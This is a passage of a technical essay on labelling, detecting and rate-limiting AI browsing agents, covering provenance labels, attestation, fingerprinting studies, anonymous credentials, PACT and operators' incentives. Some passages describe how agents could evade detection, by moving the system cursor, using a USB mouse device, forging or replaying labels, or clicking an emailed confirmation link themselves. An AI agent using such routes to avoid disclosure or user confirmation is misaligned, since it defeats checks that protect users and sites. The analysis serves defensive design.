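A future standard could attach the agent's label to smaller or larger units than a form. Suppose Alice's session lasts two minutes. The mouse moves for 40 seconds of that time, and the browser creates 60 movement events a second, or 2,400 in all. There are also 40 clicks and keystrokes. If each label takes 100 bytes, including the time and the type of action, the options compare as follows:

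| Unit | Labels | Size | What the record shows about the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event | 2,440 | 244 kB | Agent entered Saturday, Alice changed it to Friday |
| Each field's final value | 4 | 400 bytes | Alice entered the final date |
| Each form submission | 1 | 100 bytes | An agent took part somewhere |
| Whole session | 1 | 100 bytes | An agent took part in something, perhaps only the search |

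A million such sessions a day would produce 244 GB of event labels and 100 MB of form labels. A large company could store 244 GB without difficulty, but most of it would describe cursor movements irrelevant to the ticket. Labelling only clicks and keystrokes would reduce Alice's 244 kB to 4 kB.

Signing each label separately would add 156 kB for 2,440 signatures with Ed25519, or 5.9 MB with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44. A browser could avoid this by signing the list once at the end.

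The accuracy in the table assumes that the browser can identify the source of each action. It can do this for tool calls and for commands sent through its automation interface. If software moves the system cursor, however, the browser would wrongly label 2,400 movements as Alice's, and a more detailed log would only make the mistake look more convincing.

Labelling each event instead of each form does not make forgery much harder. Anyone who can change one form label in a modified browser can change 2,440 event labels with a short program. An invented log needs realistic pauses and movements to look plausible, but a forger could record a real session and reuse it.

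For a booking form, a label on each field looks like the best compromise. It would settle most questions about who entered the date while adding a few hundred bytes. A drawing program or a game has no form fields, so it would need labels on individual actions. A session label is enough for a site that only needs to count visits in which an agent took part.

### Getting the label to the server

A label on an event disappears when the page closes unless the page's code sends it somewhere. By default, the booking request contains only the form's fields:

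```
POST /bookings
Host: rail.example

from=york&to=edinburgh&date=2026-12-11&tickets=1
```

The browser knew that an agent had filled in the form, but the server receives no trace of it. To keep the information, the rail company could add a hidden field called `agent_used` to the form and set it just before submission:

```
form.addEventListener("submit", (e) => {
  form.elements.agent_used.value =
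    "agentInvoked" in e ? e.agentInvoked : "unknown";
});
```

The request would then end with `agent_used=true`. The "unknown" value is important because Safari and Firefox don't have the property. Code that treated a missing value as false would record every booking from those browsers as made without an agent.

This code doesn't run if another script on the page sends the form by calling `form.submit()`, because the browser then creates no `submit` event. It also doesn't run if an error stops the page's scripts from loading. For a JavaScript tool, the developer has to add the label inside the tool's function. If the rail company wants its payment processor to know about the agent, it has to tell the processor in a separate message.

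Once the `agent_used` value is in the request, it is a self-declared label. Any program can send `agent_used=false` without opening the page, and a person can just as easily send `agent_used=true`, perhaps to blame an agent for a purchase they regret.

### What attestation would add

Attestation could make the value harder to forge. A device or browser uses a protected key to sign a statement about the software that is running, such as "an unmodified copy of this browser". A server that trusts the key's issuer can then check the statement. Attestation has serious drawbacks for privacy and for people who use unusual browsers.

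A general statement about the browser wouldn't be enough for Alice's booking. A genuine browser can run a page in which an extension has changed `agent_used` from true to false. The browser would have to produce the label outside the reach of page scripts and extensions, and sign it together with the booking's contents. It would also have to include a nonce from the rail company, to prevent replay:

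1. The server sends the nonce `r81Kz` with the form.
2. The agent calls the tool, Alice changes the date, and the agent submits.
3. The browser signs the form's final contents, `r81Kz` and a record that an agent supplied three of the four values.
4. The server checks the signature, confirms that `r81Kz` is unused and stores the record.

A program that sent the request without a genuine browser couldn't produce the signature.

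An agent could still control the system cursor without being detected. A genuine browser on a genuine laptop would sign a statement that no agent had called a tool, even while another program on the laptop was moving the mouse. Device attestation could cover the operating system and report whether it allows such programs, but many people need them, including those who control a computer by voice or eye movement. An agent could also send clicks through a small USB device that presents itself as a mouse. The rail company could therefore rely on a signed record that an agent had used the form, but could not treat a record of no agent as proof that Alice had made the booking by hand.

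## Recognising agents that carry no label

Every label described so far depends on an operator choosing to use it. Operators decide whether to sign requests, obtain delegation tokens or pay with labelled credentials, and an agent that uses a site's ordinary buttons never triggers `agentInvoked`. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that do not use Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Even honest operators may have a reason not to label their agents, since *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses an agent that declares itself to be AI.

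If Alice's agent sends no label, the rail company has to infer what it is from traces that any visitor leaves.

### Evidence from the connection and the page

The first trace arrives before the HTTP request, in the message a browser sends to open an encrypted connection. This message lists the encryption methods and options the browser supports. The list depends on the browser's networking software, so a hash of the list serves as a rough fingerprint of that software. Agents that run inside an ordinary copy of Chrome will often have Chrome's fingerprint.

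A server can also check which headers are missing, whether they contradict each other and what order they arrive in. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that four of the six agents they tested almost never sent `Accept-Language`, the header that gives the user's preferred language. They also report that the agents' header order changed with almost every page request, whereas a person's browser keeps it fixed. They attribute this to the agents reordering headers as part of their reasoning, which seems unlikely because the browser writes the headers and the model never handles them. Another team should repeat the measurement before any site relies on it.

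Once a page loads, its scripts can read the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. They can also record every keystroke, scroll and pointer movement, and the time between them. In Kang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's agent acted in quick bursts separated by long pauses. AutoGen, an agent framework from Microsoft, left the longest gaps between page events, probably because it calls its model before each action.

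### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a test website with three tasks: booking a flight through a long form, putting three cheap keyboards in a basket, and posting a summary of a forum thread. Each visitor had a private address on the site, so the researchers knew which visitor produced each record. They tested five local agents (Atlas, Browser Use, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Skyvern) and two remote ones (ChatGPT agent and Meta's Manus). Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among the tasks. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 sessions.

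The researchers extracted 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour from each session. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify each visitor as a specific agent or a human, and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of visits attributed to an agent that really came from it with the share of that agent's visits that the classifier identified.

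| Features | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task left out of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.822 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. A local agent's fingerprint mostly reflects its user's computer. No agent's fingerprint matched a student's, but Wang and colleagues caution that this is partly because the students used other computers. An agent running in Alice's own browser could have exactly the same fingerprint as Alice.

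Behaviour separated the visitors much better. Typing alone showed large differences:

| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Average gap between keys | Average time a key is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typed | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Last 20 characters typed, any earlier ones inserted at once | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
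| Claude for Chrome | Inserted at once; typed when the prompt demanded it | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Comet | Pasted | None | Not comparable |

The students' pointers left continuous, curved trails, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Skyvern and Manus also tended to jump to the part of the page they wanted. Other agents scrolled in short steps, probably because they had to look at a new screenshot after each one. ChatGPT agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did, so long scrolling alone does not indicate a human.

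The classifier needs time to collect this evidence. Its score levelled off after about a minute when it used both kinds of features, but took about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most of the agents had finished their tasks.

Wang and colleagues then put the site behind Cloudflare's free bot controls and switched on its two settings for AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some related requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers. Only Manus could not complete them. It is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

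The paper reports that FP-Agent detected all seven agents and Cloudflare detected one. The comparison favours FP-Agent because the researchers had trained its classifier on those seven agents doing the same three tasks, whereas Cloudflare's free settings mainly target crawlers and have to work on millions of sites. The test also didn't measure Cloudflare's paid bot management. It does show that a small site shouldn't expect the free settings to stop a local agent.

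### Two studies that add network evidence

Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. They designed five scenarios in which agents might read a page differently from people:

- Near-identical forms, only some of which have a working button.
- A scrolling panel with a button at the bottom that reveals more text.
- A button that appears only when the pointer is over its panel.
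- A quiz whose answer buttons have misleading names in the page's code.
- A button whose confirmation appears after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

Each agent went through the pages 30 times. Thirty people and three conventional crawlers supplied the comparison.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, left behaviour out and used only technical traits. They compared people with six AI agents and with older automation tools, using 1,383 recorded visits. The two studies report these accuracies:

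| Evidence | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Not used alone | 0.596 |
| Connection handshake | 0.767 | 0.454 |
| HTTP headers | 0.820 | Included in browser traits |
| Browser traits | Not used | 0.931 |
| Timing of requests | 0.857 | Not used |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.000 | Not used |
| All evidence in the study | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Kang and colleagues' 100% applies to complete visits. After three requests, the F1 score was a little over 60%. A site has seen little behaviour by then, so it has to rely mostly on the handshake and headers, which were almost the same for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. The classifier never correctly identified Gemini's agent from the handshake alone or the headers alone. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site start visitors on a page with nothing sensitive, to gain time. The rail company already has such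 a page, since Alice's agent must search for trains before it can buy a ticket.

Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that ChatGPT agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. Such values make an agent easy to recognise when its operator runs thousands of identical cloud browsers. Local agents are harder to recognise, and in Fayolle et al.'s data they often had the same handshake as Chrome.

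A site that recognises an agent also has to decide what to do with it. Fayolle and colleagues point out that a site may want to admit some agents for legitimate tasks, such as booking a train ticket, while restricting other bots.

### What a perfect score can support

None of the three studies tested many people. A detector that wrongly flags a fraction *p* of all people has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on *n* of them. With 30 people, that chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so Kang and colleagues' perfect result is compatible with a detector that misjudges nearly one person in ten. For the roughly 109 human sessions in the test portion of Wang and colleagues' data, the same calculation gives an upper limit on *p* of about 2.7%. That limit is optimistic because the calculation treats sessions by the same student as independent.

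The human traffic in these studies was also unusually uniform. All 30 of Kang and colleagues' participants used one laptop belonging to the researchers, who wanted to keep participants' own addresses out of the logs. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the laptop. The researchers checked for this by removing the features most likely to identify a device or network, and the combined score stayed at 100%. Fayolle and colleagues had 40 human visits, which they made themselves on two Linux machines. Their score of 0.993 is good evidence that those agents can be told apart, but it gives little indication of how the method would classify the rail company's customers.

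A classifier can also distinguish agents from people using differences that have little to do with being human. In Kang and colleagues' test, four agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, while the people were told to complete every page. The behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could have separated those four agents from the people without examining pointer movements.

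In FP-Agent, the most important behavioural feature was whether the visitor had pasted anything. The students were entering short or invented details, so they had little to paste. A real customer might paste a booking reference or use dictation software that inserts a whole sentence at once.

The same problem affects *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026). They found that three detectors limited to the answers "human" and "bot" classified 30% to 39% of agents as human. Adding "agent" as a third answer removed the error on their benchmark. However, their human records came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so some of the difference between them may come from the tasks. They also conclude that their detector recognises how automation software produces page events, rather than any sign of a model's reasoning.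 It might therefore classify the rail company's own automated tests as an agent.

Methods for recognising unlabelled agents may be less accurate in practice than in controlled tests. This has happened in website fingerprinting, which tries to work out from encrypted traffic which site a person is visiting. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* tested nine leading methods on 20 modern websites, and their high accuracy in controlled settings did not carry over. Every method scored below 10% when trained only on scripted browsing.

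### How many people a detector would misjudge

FP-Agent's perfect score on 109 human sessions can't rule out that it wrongly flags 1% of people. A detector with that error rate would still have about a one in three chance of making no mistakes in that many sessions.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on how many visitors are agents. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that the large bot-traffic figures from Cloudflare and the security company Imperva don't isolate AI agents. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, or about 0.35% after excluding ordinary bots. Packer sells a detection service and so has no obvious reason to understate the number, though the count leaves out any agents the service missed.

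Suppose the rail company has a million visits after removing ordinary bots. At Packer's share, 3,500 are by agents and 996,500 by people. Even if the detector finds every agent, which is a generous assumption, it will also flag 1% of the visits by people, or about 10,000. Only 26% of the roughly 13,500 flagged visits would then be by agents, so blocking them all would stop nearly three visits by people for every one by an agent.

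| Share of visits by agents | False-positive rate | Human visits flagged, per million visits | Share of flagged visits that are by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 2.7% | 26,900 | 12% |
| 0.35% | 1% | 9,970 | 26% |
| 0.35% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 78% |
| 3.5% | 1% | 9,650 | 78% |

At agents' current share of visits, a detector could mistake only about one person in 5,400 for an agent if 95% of the visits it flags are to be by agents. To show that a detector is that accurate, researchers would need to test it on about 16,000 people without it mistaking any of them for an agent.

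The situation in the last row may arrive soon. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports DataDome's finding that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents' share of visits grew at that pace, it would increase tenfold in about 20 months. The flags would then be right more often, but nearly as many people would still be wrongly flagged as agents.

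Detectors would also mistake some customers for agents more often than others. A disabled customer who controls a computer by voice or with a switch may leave no pointer trail and pause irregularly, so a detector with a low average error could still lock them out on every visit. None of the three studies reports results for such users.

### Agents that change with each release

A fingerprint describes one version of an agent. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT's agent paste text and jump the pointer from click to click, while Kang and colleagues recorded the agent typing character by character and moving the pointer between clicks. The tasks and the way each team measured movement may explain part of the difference, but a site that had copied its rules from the first study could have missed the agent in the second.

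Fayolle and colleagues noticed that several tools changed during their four months of work. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents.

New agents are a bigger gap. Meta's Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October and Comet sent 3.6%, according to HUMAN Security figures cited in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). None of the three fingerprinting studies included Muse. FP-Agent's classifier has labels only for humans and seven agents, so it would mislabel Muse, though it might still distinguish it from people.

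A vendor can retrain a commercial detector on new traffic every week, whereas the detector in a research paper stays as published. Retraining requires examples that someone has correctly marked as agent or human. Agents that sign their requests could supply some of these, but there would still be none from local agents that never identify themselves, which sites most need help recognising.

### Limiting the action instead

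Loosemore advises organisations against defences that depend on detecting agents. A local agent can use the customer's own session, so a valid login shows that someone controls the account but doesn't prove that a person took the action.

His alternative is to put limits on any action with serious consequences, whoever performs it. The rail company might set these:

| Control | What the company does | Mistake it limits |
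|---|---|---|
| Cap | Allows £150 of tickets per account per day without a further check | The agent repeats an order |
| Fresh confirmation | Shows the date, train and price on Alice's phone and asks for her fingerprint | The agent picks Saturday instead of Friday |
| Receipt | Immediately sends Alice a record of what the account bought | Alice didn't know about the purchase |
| Undo | Cancels free of charge for one hour | Alice notices the mistake after paying |

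The confirmation has to reach Alice somewhere the agent can't answer it. If the company emails her a link and her agent can use the browser where her email is open, the agent can click the link itself. A fingerprint check on her phone avoids this, but it interrupts her, so the company should save it for unusual or expensive purchases.

An undo period would also let an account reserve seats in bulk and cancel them for free, so the company would need to cap the number of seats one account can hold. Some actions can't be reversed. Once an agent has read Alice's travel history, cancelling the session doesn't take the information back, so the check has to happen before the agent gets access.

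These controls protect account holders from bad transactions. They do much less to stop a visitor from collecting fares without logging in, or to address the problem of advertisements that an agent's user never sees. To curb fare collection, the company can limit how many searches it answers from one source, whether a person or a program sends them.

Detection can still help the company decide when to ask for confirmation. In the earlier example, blocking every flagged visit would have turned away about 10,000 people. If the company instead asked flagged visitors to confirm before paying, most of those people would never see the question because they were only looking up trains. The rest could confirm and buy their tickets.

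## Privacy, and labels that do not identify the user

The rail company can limit how many fares one visitor looks up only if it can recognise that visitor's later requests. Recognising them also lets it keep a history of what the visitor does. Two visits are "linkable" if someone can tell that the same client made them, even without knowing the client's name.

Suppose Alice's agent runs on her laptop and has its own key, published at `https://agent.example/keys/7731`. On Monday it reads a debt charity's advice page, on Wednesday it looks up a clinic in Edinburgh, and on Thursday it buys her train ticket. All three sites receive the same key address, but only the rail company gets her name. If the sites compare logs, or if one company checks signatures for all of them, the earlier visits can also be traced to her.

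Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, not a person. They also recommend replacing keys and avoiding long-lived key identifiers. Replacing the key wouldn't help Alice much, because the address that identifies her agent would stay the same. She needs an address shared with the operator's other users.

A shared key is a problem for a local agent, because users could extract it from their laptops. If the operator instead signs each request on its own servers, it learns which sites Alice's agent visits. A personal key address also leaks some of this, because the operator can infer from a download of her key that her agent has probably just contacted a site. Meunier and Major ask that directory servers not log personal data from these downloads. Their protocol has no anonymous mode, and they write that an agent that avoids identifying itself should use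 something else.

### Why a hashed email address still identifies Alice

An operator might send sites a hash of Alice's email address so that they can recognise her without learning it. But the same input always gives the same hash:

```
sent to rail.example:     hash("alice@mail.example") = 9d04...
sent to airline.example:  hash("alice@mail.example") = 9d04...
```

The two companies can match their records on `9d04...` without recovering the address. Although a good hash function can't be reversed, they can often recover the address too, by hashing a list of guesses and looking for a match. At ten million hashes a second, a computer can try a marketing list of 500 million addresses in 50 seconds. Alice's customer number, 48213, is even easier to find, because the same computer can try all 100,000 five-digit numbers in a hundredth of a second.

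The operator can prevent both attacks by using a secret to give Alice a different value at each site, much like Cloudflare's Hashed User ID. The options compare as follows:

| What the site receives | Can the rail company link Alice's visits? | Can the rail company and the airline match her? | Who can trace the value to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of her email address | Yes | Yes | Anyone with a list that includes the address |
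| Separate value for each site | Yes | Not from the value | Whoever holds the secret |
| New random value for each request | No | No | The operator, if it keeps a record |

A separate value for each site doesn't stop the companies from matching her in other ways, such as by the email address she gives both when she books. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note from its Technical Architecture Group, states that a browser fails to protect its user if it sends a shared identifying cookie to content embedded in unrelated sites, but not if it reveals a stable IP address, which is currently unavoidable. This distinction seems sensible, and by the same reasoning an agent that sent the same hashed address everywhere would be failing Alice.

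A new random value for each request gives her the most privacy, but it is useless to the rail company, which can't link her requests to each other and so can't count them.

### Signing a token without seeing it

An anonymous credential lets a site enforce a limit without linking the requests. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how this could work for agents with Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol for single-use tokens:

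1. Alice logs in to her agent's operator, which allows each user, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. The agent's software generates a random 32-byte value.
3. It disguises, or "blinds", the value and sends it to an issuer that trusts the operator.
4. The issuer signs the blinded value and returns it.
5. The software removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the original value. The value and its signature are the token.
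6. The agent sends the token to the rail company with a search.
7. The company checks the signature and confirms that it has never received this value before.

In one standard version, which uses RSA signatures, blinding is a multiplication. Real keys contain a number of about 617 digits, but small numbers show the principle. Suppose the issuer's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and its secret number is 7. Every result below is the remainder after division by 33:

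| Who | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's software blinds the token 5 with the random number 2 | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| The issuer signs what it received | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Alice's software removes the blinding | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| The rail company checks the signature 14 | 14³ = 2,744 | 5, which matches the token |

The issuer's log contains 7 and 28, and the rail company's contains 5 and 14. If the token had been 4 and the random number 10, the issuer would also have received 7. Alice's entry in the issuer's log therefore fits either token, and no amount of computing power can show which was hers.

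The limit depends on the operator, because the issuer can't tell how many tokens each user gets. Cloudflare argues that operators have a reason to be strict, since an issuer can stop trusting one that hands out too many.

According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company's infrastructure handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. But the protocol suits agents poorly in three ways. With RSA, issuing each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. Two sites that receive the same token can link the visits, so an operator can't simply give a user 100 requests at every site. And if a user with 100 tokens starts scraping after ten requests, nobody can cancel the other 90.

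### Credentials that can count

The IETF's Privacy Pass group is considering two designs that replace the batch of tokens with one reusable credential. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), Alice's software contacts the issuer once and then derives up to a fixed number of unlinkable tokens for each site. The software can use several tokens at once, which helps when a page needs 50 files. The issuer can't withdraw the credential.

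With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a balance. Suppose the rail company starts Alice with 20 credits. Her agent spends one on a search and receives a new credential with a balance of 19. The company can charge five credits for a suspicious request, or lock the agent out by not returning a credential. The agent has to wait for each new credential before it makes its next request.

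The company must not be able to read Alice's balance. Otherwise, it could give her an unusual balance, such as 1,917 credits, and recognise her when a visitor with 1,916 came back. Her software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balance is in the allowed range without revealing it. For a balance of 12, the software proves that it has a set of hidden binary digits (1100) that represent the hidden balance, and the company learns only that she has enough credit.

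Cloudflare measured each step of these schemes, and its figures give the following totals for 1,000 requests. VOPRF is the other standard type of Privacy Pass token, and only a holder of the issuer's secret key can check tokens of this type.

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 812 kB |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 99 ms | 57 ms | 160 kB |
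| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 289 kB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 2,008 kB |

Issuing ARC and ACT credentials takes almost no server time, but checking them takes much more. Single-use tokens based on VOPRF take less server time in total than either, while those based on RSA, which Cloudflare calls the most widely used version, take more. Cloudflare's conclusion that servers currently do less work to issue and check single-use tokens than to check the new credentials is therefore true only of VOPRF. A site that leaves the issuing to another company would still prefer RSA, because it would only have to check the tokens, which is faster than checking ARC or ACT credentials. A rail company's servers could handle even ACT, which takes under two milliseconds a request, though its two kilobytes per request would be noticeable on a slow connection.

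A more serious drawback is that a site needs the issuer's secret key to check an ARC or ACT credential, so only sites behind Cloudflare could accept credentials issued by Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible, but less efficient.

### Letting one site vouch for a visitor to another

A first-time visitor has no credential, so a site needs some reason to grant one. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a design for this, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla (2026) explains that a site needs evidence that the visitor has something an attacker can't easily obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or an established account.

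Suppose Alice subscribes to a newspaper. The newspaper acts as an "anchor" and gives her browser an endorsement. When she first visits the rail company, her browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential that holds a balance, much as in ACT. The company, acting as "moderator", learns that one of the anchors it trusts has endorsed her, but not which one. It therefore has to give every newcomer the same starting balance, set for the least reliable of those anchors. It can then raise the balance of those who behave well.

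Alice's agent can take part using her own credential, in which case she loses access if it misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent's operator can be an anchor for its agents, and each site can decide whether to accept that anchor. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) write in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft of the underlying protocol, that a site can't tell from a user's credential whether the user or the agent is present. The agent's behaviour may still reveal that it isn't the user.

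The paper also describes ways the anonymity can fail. If a moderator trusts only one anchor, it knows which anchor endorsed Alice. If her browser answers slowly, the moderator may infer that the browser has just fetched a new credential, and can connect the two steps. Her IP address remains visible throughout. The paper's goals include privacy that survives quantum computers, because someone could record today's messages and use them to identify people years later.

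PACT is at an early stage. Nobody could use it at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026), and the IETF has set up a mailing list for the protocol that does not belong to a working group. Even a finished version would protect privacy mainly during browsing, because the company knows who Alice is once she logs in to use her railcard.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

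Cloudflare argues that a system for controlling access can have at most two of three properties:

- A decentralised and anonymous system, such as today's web, can't hold anyone accountable, because a blocked visitor can return with a new account.
- A decentralised and accountable system, such as "Log in with" buttons, requires people to reveal who they are.
- An anonymous and accountable system probably needs central rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used example.

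Whether this is right depends on what "accountable" means. If it means that a visitor who makes too many requests loses access, PACT is an attempt to provide all three properties, with many independent anchors and moderators. A calculation based on Schlesinger and colleagues' draft shows that the properties still conflict. If a scraper can make 50 searches before losing a credential, and has endorsements from three anchors, it gets 150 searches. If the rail company accepts 30 anchors and the scraper has an endorsement from each, it gets 1,500. To hold the total at 150, the company would have to cut every newcomer's allowance to five searches, including Alice's. An open system is therefore possible, but honest visitors would have lower limits.

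If accountability means that a site can find out who misbehaved, anonymity rules it out even in a fully centralised system. Rescorla and Barnes accept this limit in their design for anonymous bots. A site can limit each bot's requests or admit only bots that meet some standard, but it can't block a particular bot or audit what it has done. They consider this an advantage, because a site that can't tell bots apart can't discriminate between them. A site could narrow down a bot's identity by relying on many specialised anchors, each with few members, but that would weaken every bot's anonymity.

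So Cloudflare's claim holds for identifying offenders, where only two of the three properties conflict, but it is too strong for rate limits. Cloudflare is still working towards all three. It calls decentralisation "mandatory on the open Web" but admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to achieve it.

ai.rud.is (2026), a critical commentary on PACT, predicts that people will farm endorsements, which would raise the number each scraper holds. The obvious remedy is to tie endorsements to physical devices, and the commentary warns that this would revive an idea that Google had already given up.

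### Web Environment Integrity

Web Environment Integrity was a proposal for device attestation in browsers that Google abandoned in 2023. A device would have sent a site an attestation of the browser, operating system and hardware in use.

Attestation appeals to sites because a limit for each device is hard to evade. An attacker can open a million email accounts far more cheaply than it can buy a million phones. The check also needs no puzzle, login or new account. Apple has used a narrower form since 2022 in its Private Access Tokens, which give each user a limited batch of single-use tokens. Mozilla opposes the approach but accepts that Apple's tokens prevent sites from linking visits and show that rate limits are useful.

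Mozilla's main objection is that Google's proposal would have let the attesting company decide which devices and operating systems to approve, and let each site decide which browsers to accept. A new browser that no site accepted could hardly have found users. Mozilla had an interest in preventing this because it makes a smaller rival to Chrome, but the argument applies equally to a new agent. Apple's tokens don't report which browser someone uses, but they still require a device over which the manufacturer keeps ultimate control. They also depend on the attester and the issuer not colluding to track users, which would be hard to guarantee if anyone could take on those roles.

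Apple's version of attestation remains in use, so Google's withdrawal doesn't show that attestation fails technically. Google's proposal would have let sites exclude unusual browsers, but it would have done little to help them tell whether Alice or her local agent was clicking, because a local agent can move the mouse from outside the browser.

Cloudflare sees a similar danger in anonymous credentials, because a system that can prove "solved a puzzle" can also prove "owns an approved phone", and sites may start to require the latter. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still use the web. Cloudflare says the effort should stop if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

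### Whether a browser should tell the site

A site can receive any of these credentials without its operator learning that an agent is present. Some people consider that a fault, while others think the operator is not entitled to know.

The W3C note, published on 22 October 2026, gives the strongest support to the users' side. It counts both browsers and AI systems that act on websites for someone as user agents, and says a user agent should put its user's interests before those of its maker or anyone else. A user agent should reveal as little data as possible, and only what its user is willing to share. Its duty of honesty is to the user, so Alice's agent must tell her clearly what it has done, but the note doesn't require it to tell the rail company.

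On this view, a browser shouldn't switch on a label such as `agentInvoked` for every site without considering whether it serves Alice, especially since some sites refuse agents that declare themselves. She could still choose to send one. The note also allows a user agent to help its user make a binding commitment in return for a service. A credential that limits her to 20 searches would fit that description well, and wouldn't reveal who or what was searching. The note has limited authority because neither W3C nor its members endorse such documents.

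Sites have good reasons to want more information. Cloudflare points out that a publisher can't tell whether an agent is fetching an article for one reader or to train a model that will serve a million. The publisher may also need to know that a person will see the advertisements that pay for the article. Yet in April Cloudflare found no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand, and said both need anonymity. Its November paper on cloud agents puts more emphasis on letting sites hold the user, the agent and the operator responsible.

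The answer can reasonably vary by action. When Alice's agent looks up a timetable, a rate limit protects the rail company and a label adds little. When the agent buys a ticket, the company already knows whose account it is using, so a label reduces her privacy less and could help settle a dispute about who chose the date.

Advertising is a harder problem, because rate limits don't help a newspaper when a single, well-behaved agent reads an article and skips the advertisements. Cloudflare expects more publishers to require an account before showing anything if they can't find a better signal. Alice would then have to give her email address to read an article, and the newspaper would learn far more about her than the fact that she was using an agent.

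## Why operators do or do not label their agents

A label that reveals nothing about Alice can still cost her agent's operator money. The rail company might use the label to admit the agent, refuse it, charge it or send it a different page. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can now block some agents only on pages with advertisements. The operator has to guess whether sites will treat the agent better with a label or without one.

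### When an honest label pays

Suppose the operator earns £1 for each booking its agents complete, and they attempt 10,000 bookings a month. Signing costs the operator £200 a month. Three numbers then decide whether it should sign:

- *a*, the share of labelled attempts that sites let through
- *d*, the chance that a site recognises an unlabelled agent
- *b*, the chance that the site blocks an agent it has recognised

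With labels, the operator earns 10,000*a* − 200 pounds. Without them, it earns 10,000(1 − *db*). The study of cloaking described earlier found that about one site in five refuses agents that declare themselves, so take *a* as 0.8. Labelling then earns £7,800, and the alternative depends on the sites:

| Unlabelled agents that sites recognise | Recognised agents that sites block | Income without labels | Better choice |
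|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | £9,000 | No label |
| 50% | 20% | £9,000 | No label |
| 50% | All | £5,000 | Label |
| 90% | All | £1,000 | Label |

Operators benefit from labelling their agents honestly once sites block more than 22% of unlabelled attempts. Few sites can be that strict, because their detectors also flag people. A site that wants agents' business can instead treat labelled agents better, which doesn't shut out any human customers. If sites block only 10% of unlabelled attempts, operators benefit from labelling once sites admit more than 92% of labelled ones.

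Charging labelled agents has the opposite effect. A fee of 25p per booking would cut the operator's income with labels to £5,800, which is more than £5,000 but less than £9,000.

Sites find local agents harder to recognise, so *d* is lower for them and their operators have less reason to label. An operator can also sign its requests only on sites that welcome agents. Loosemore recommends the rule "No signature, no entry" for agents that make consequential requests. This raises *b* to 1 but does not change *d*, so an agent in Alice's logged-in browser still gets in as Alice. Loosemore therefore also recommends limits on actions.

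The example leaves out what happens to an operator that a site catches. It may lose the site's trust, or face a lawsuit.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

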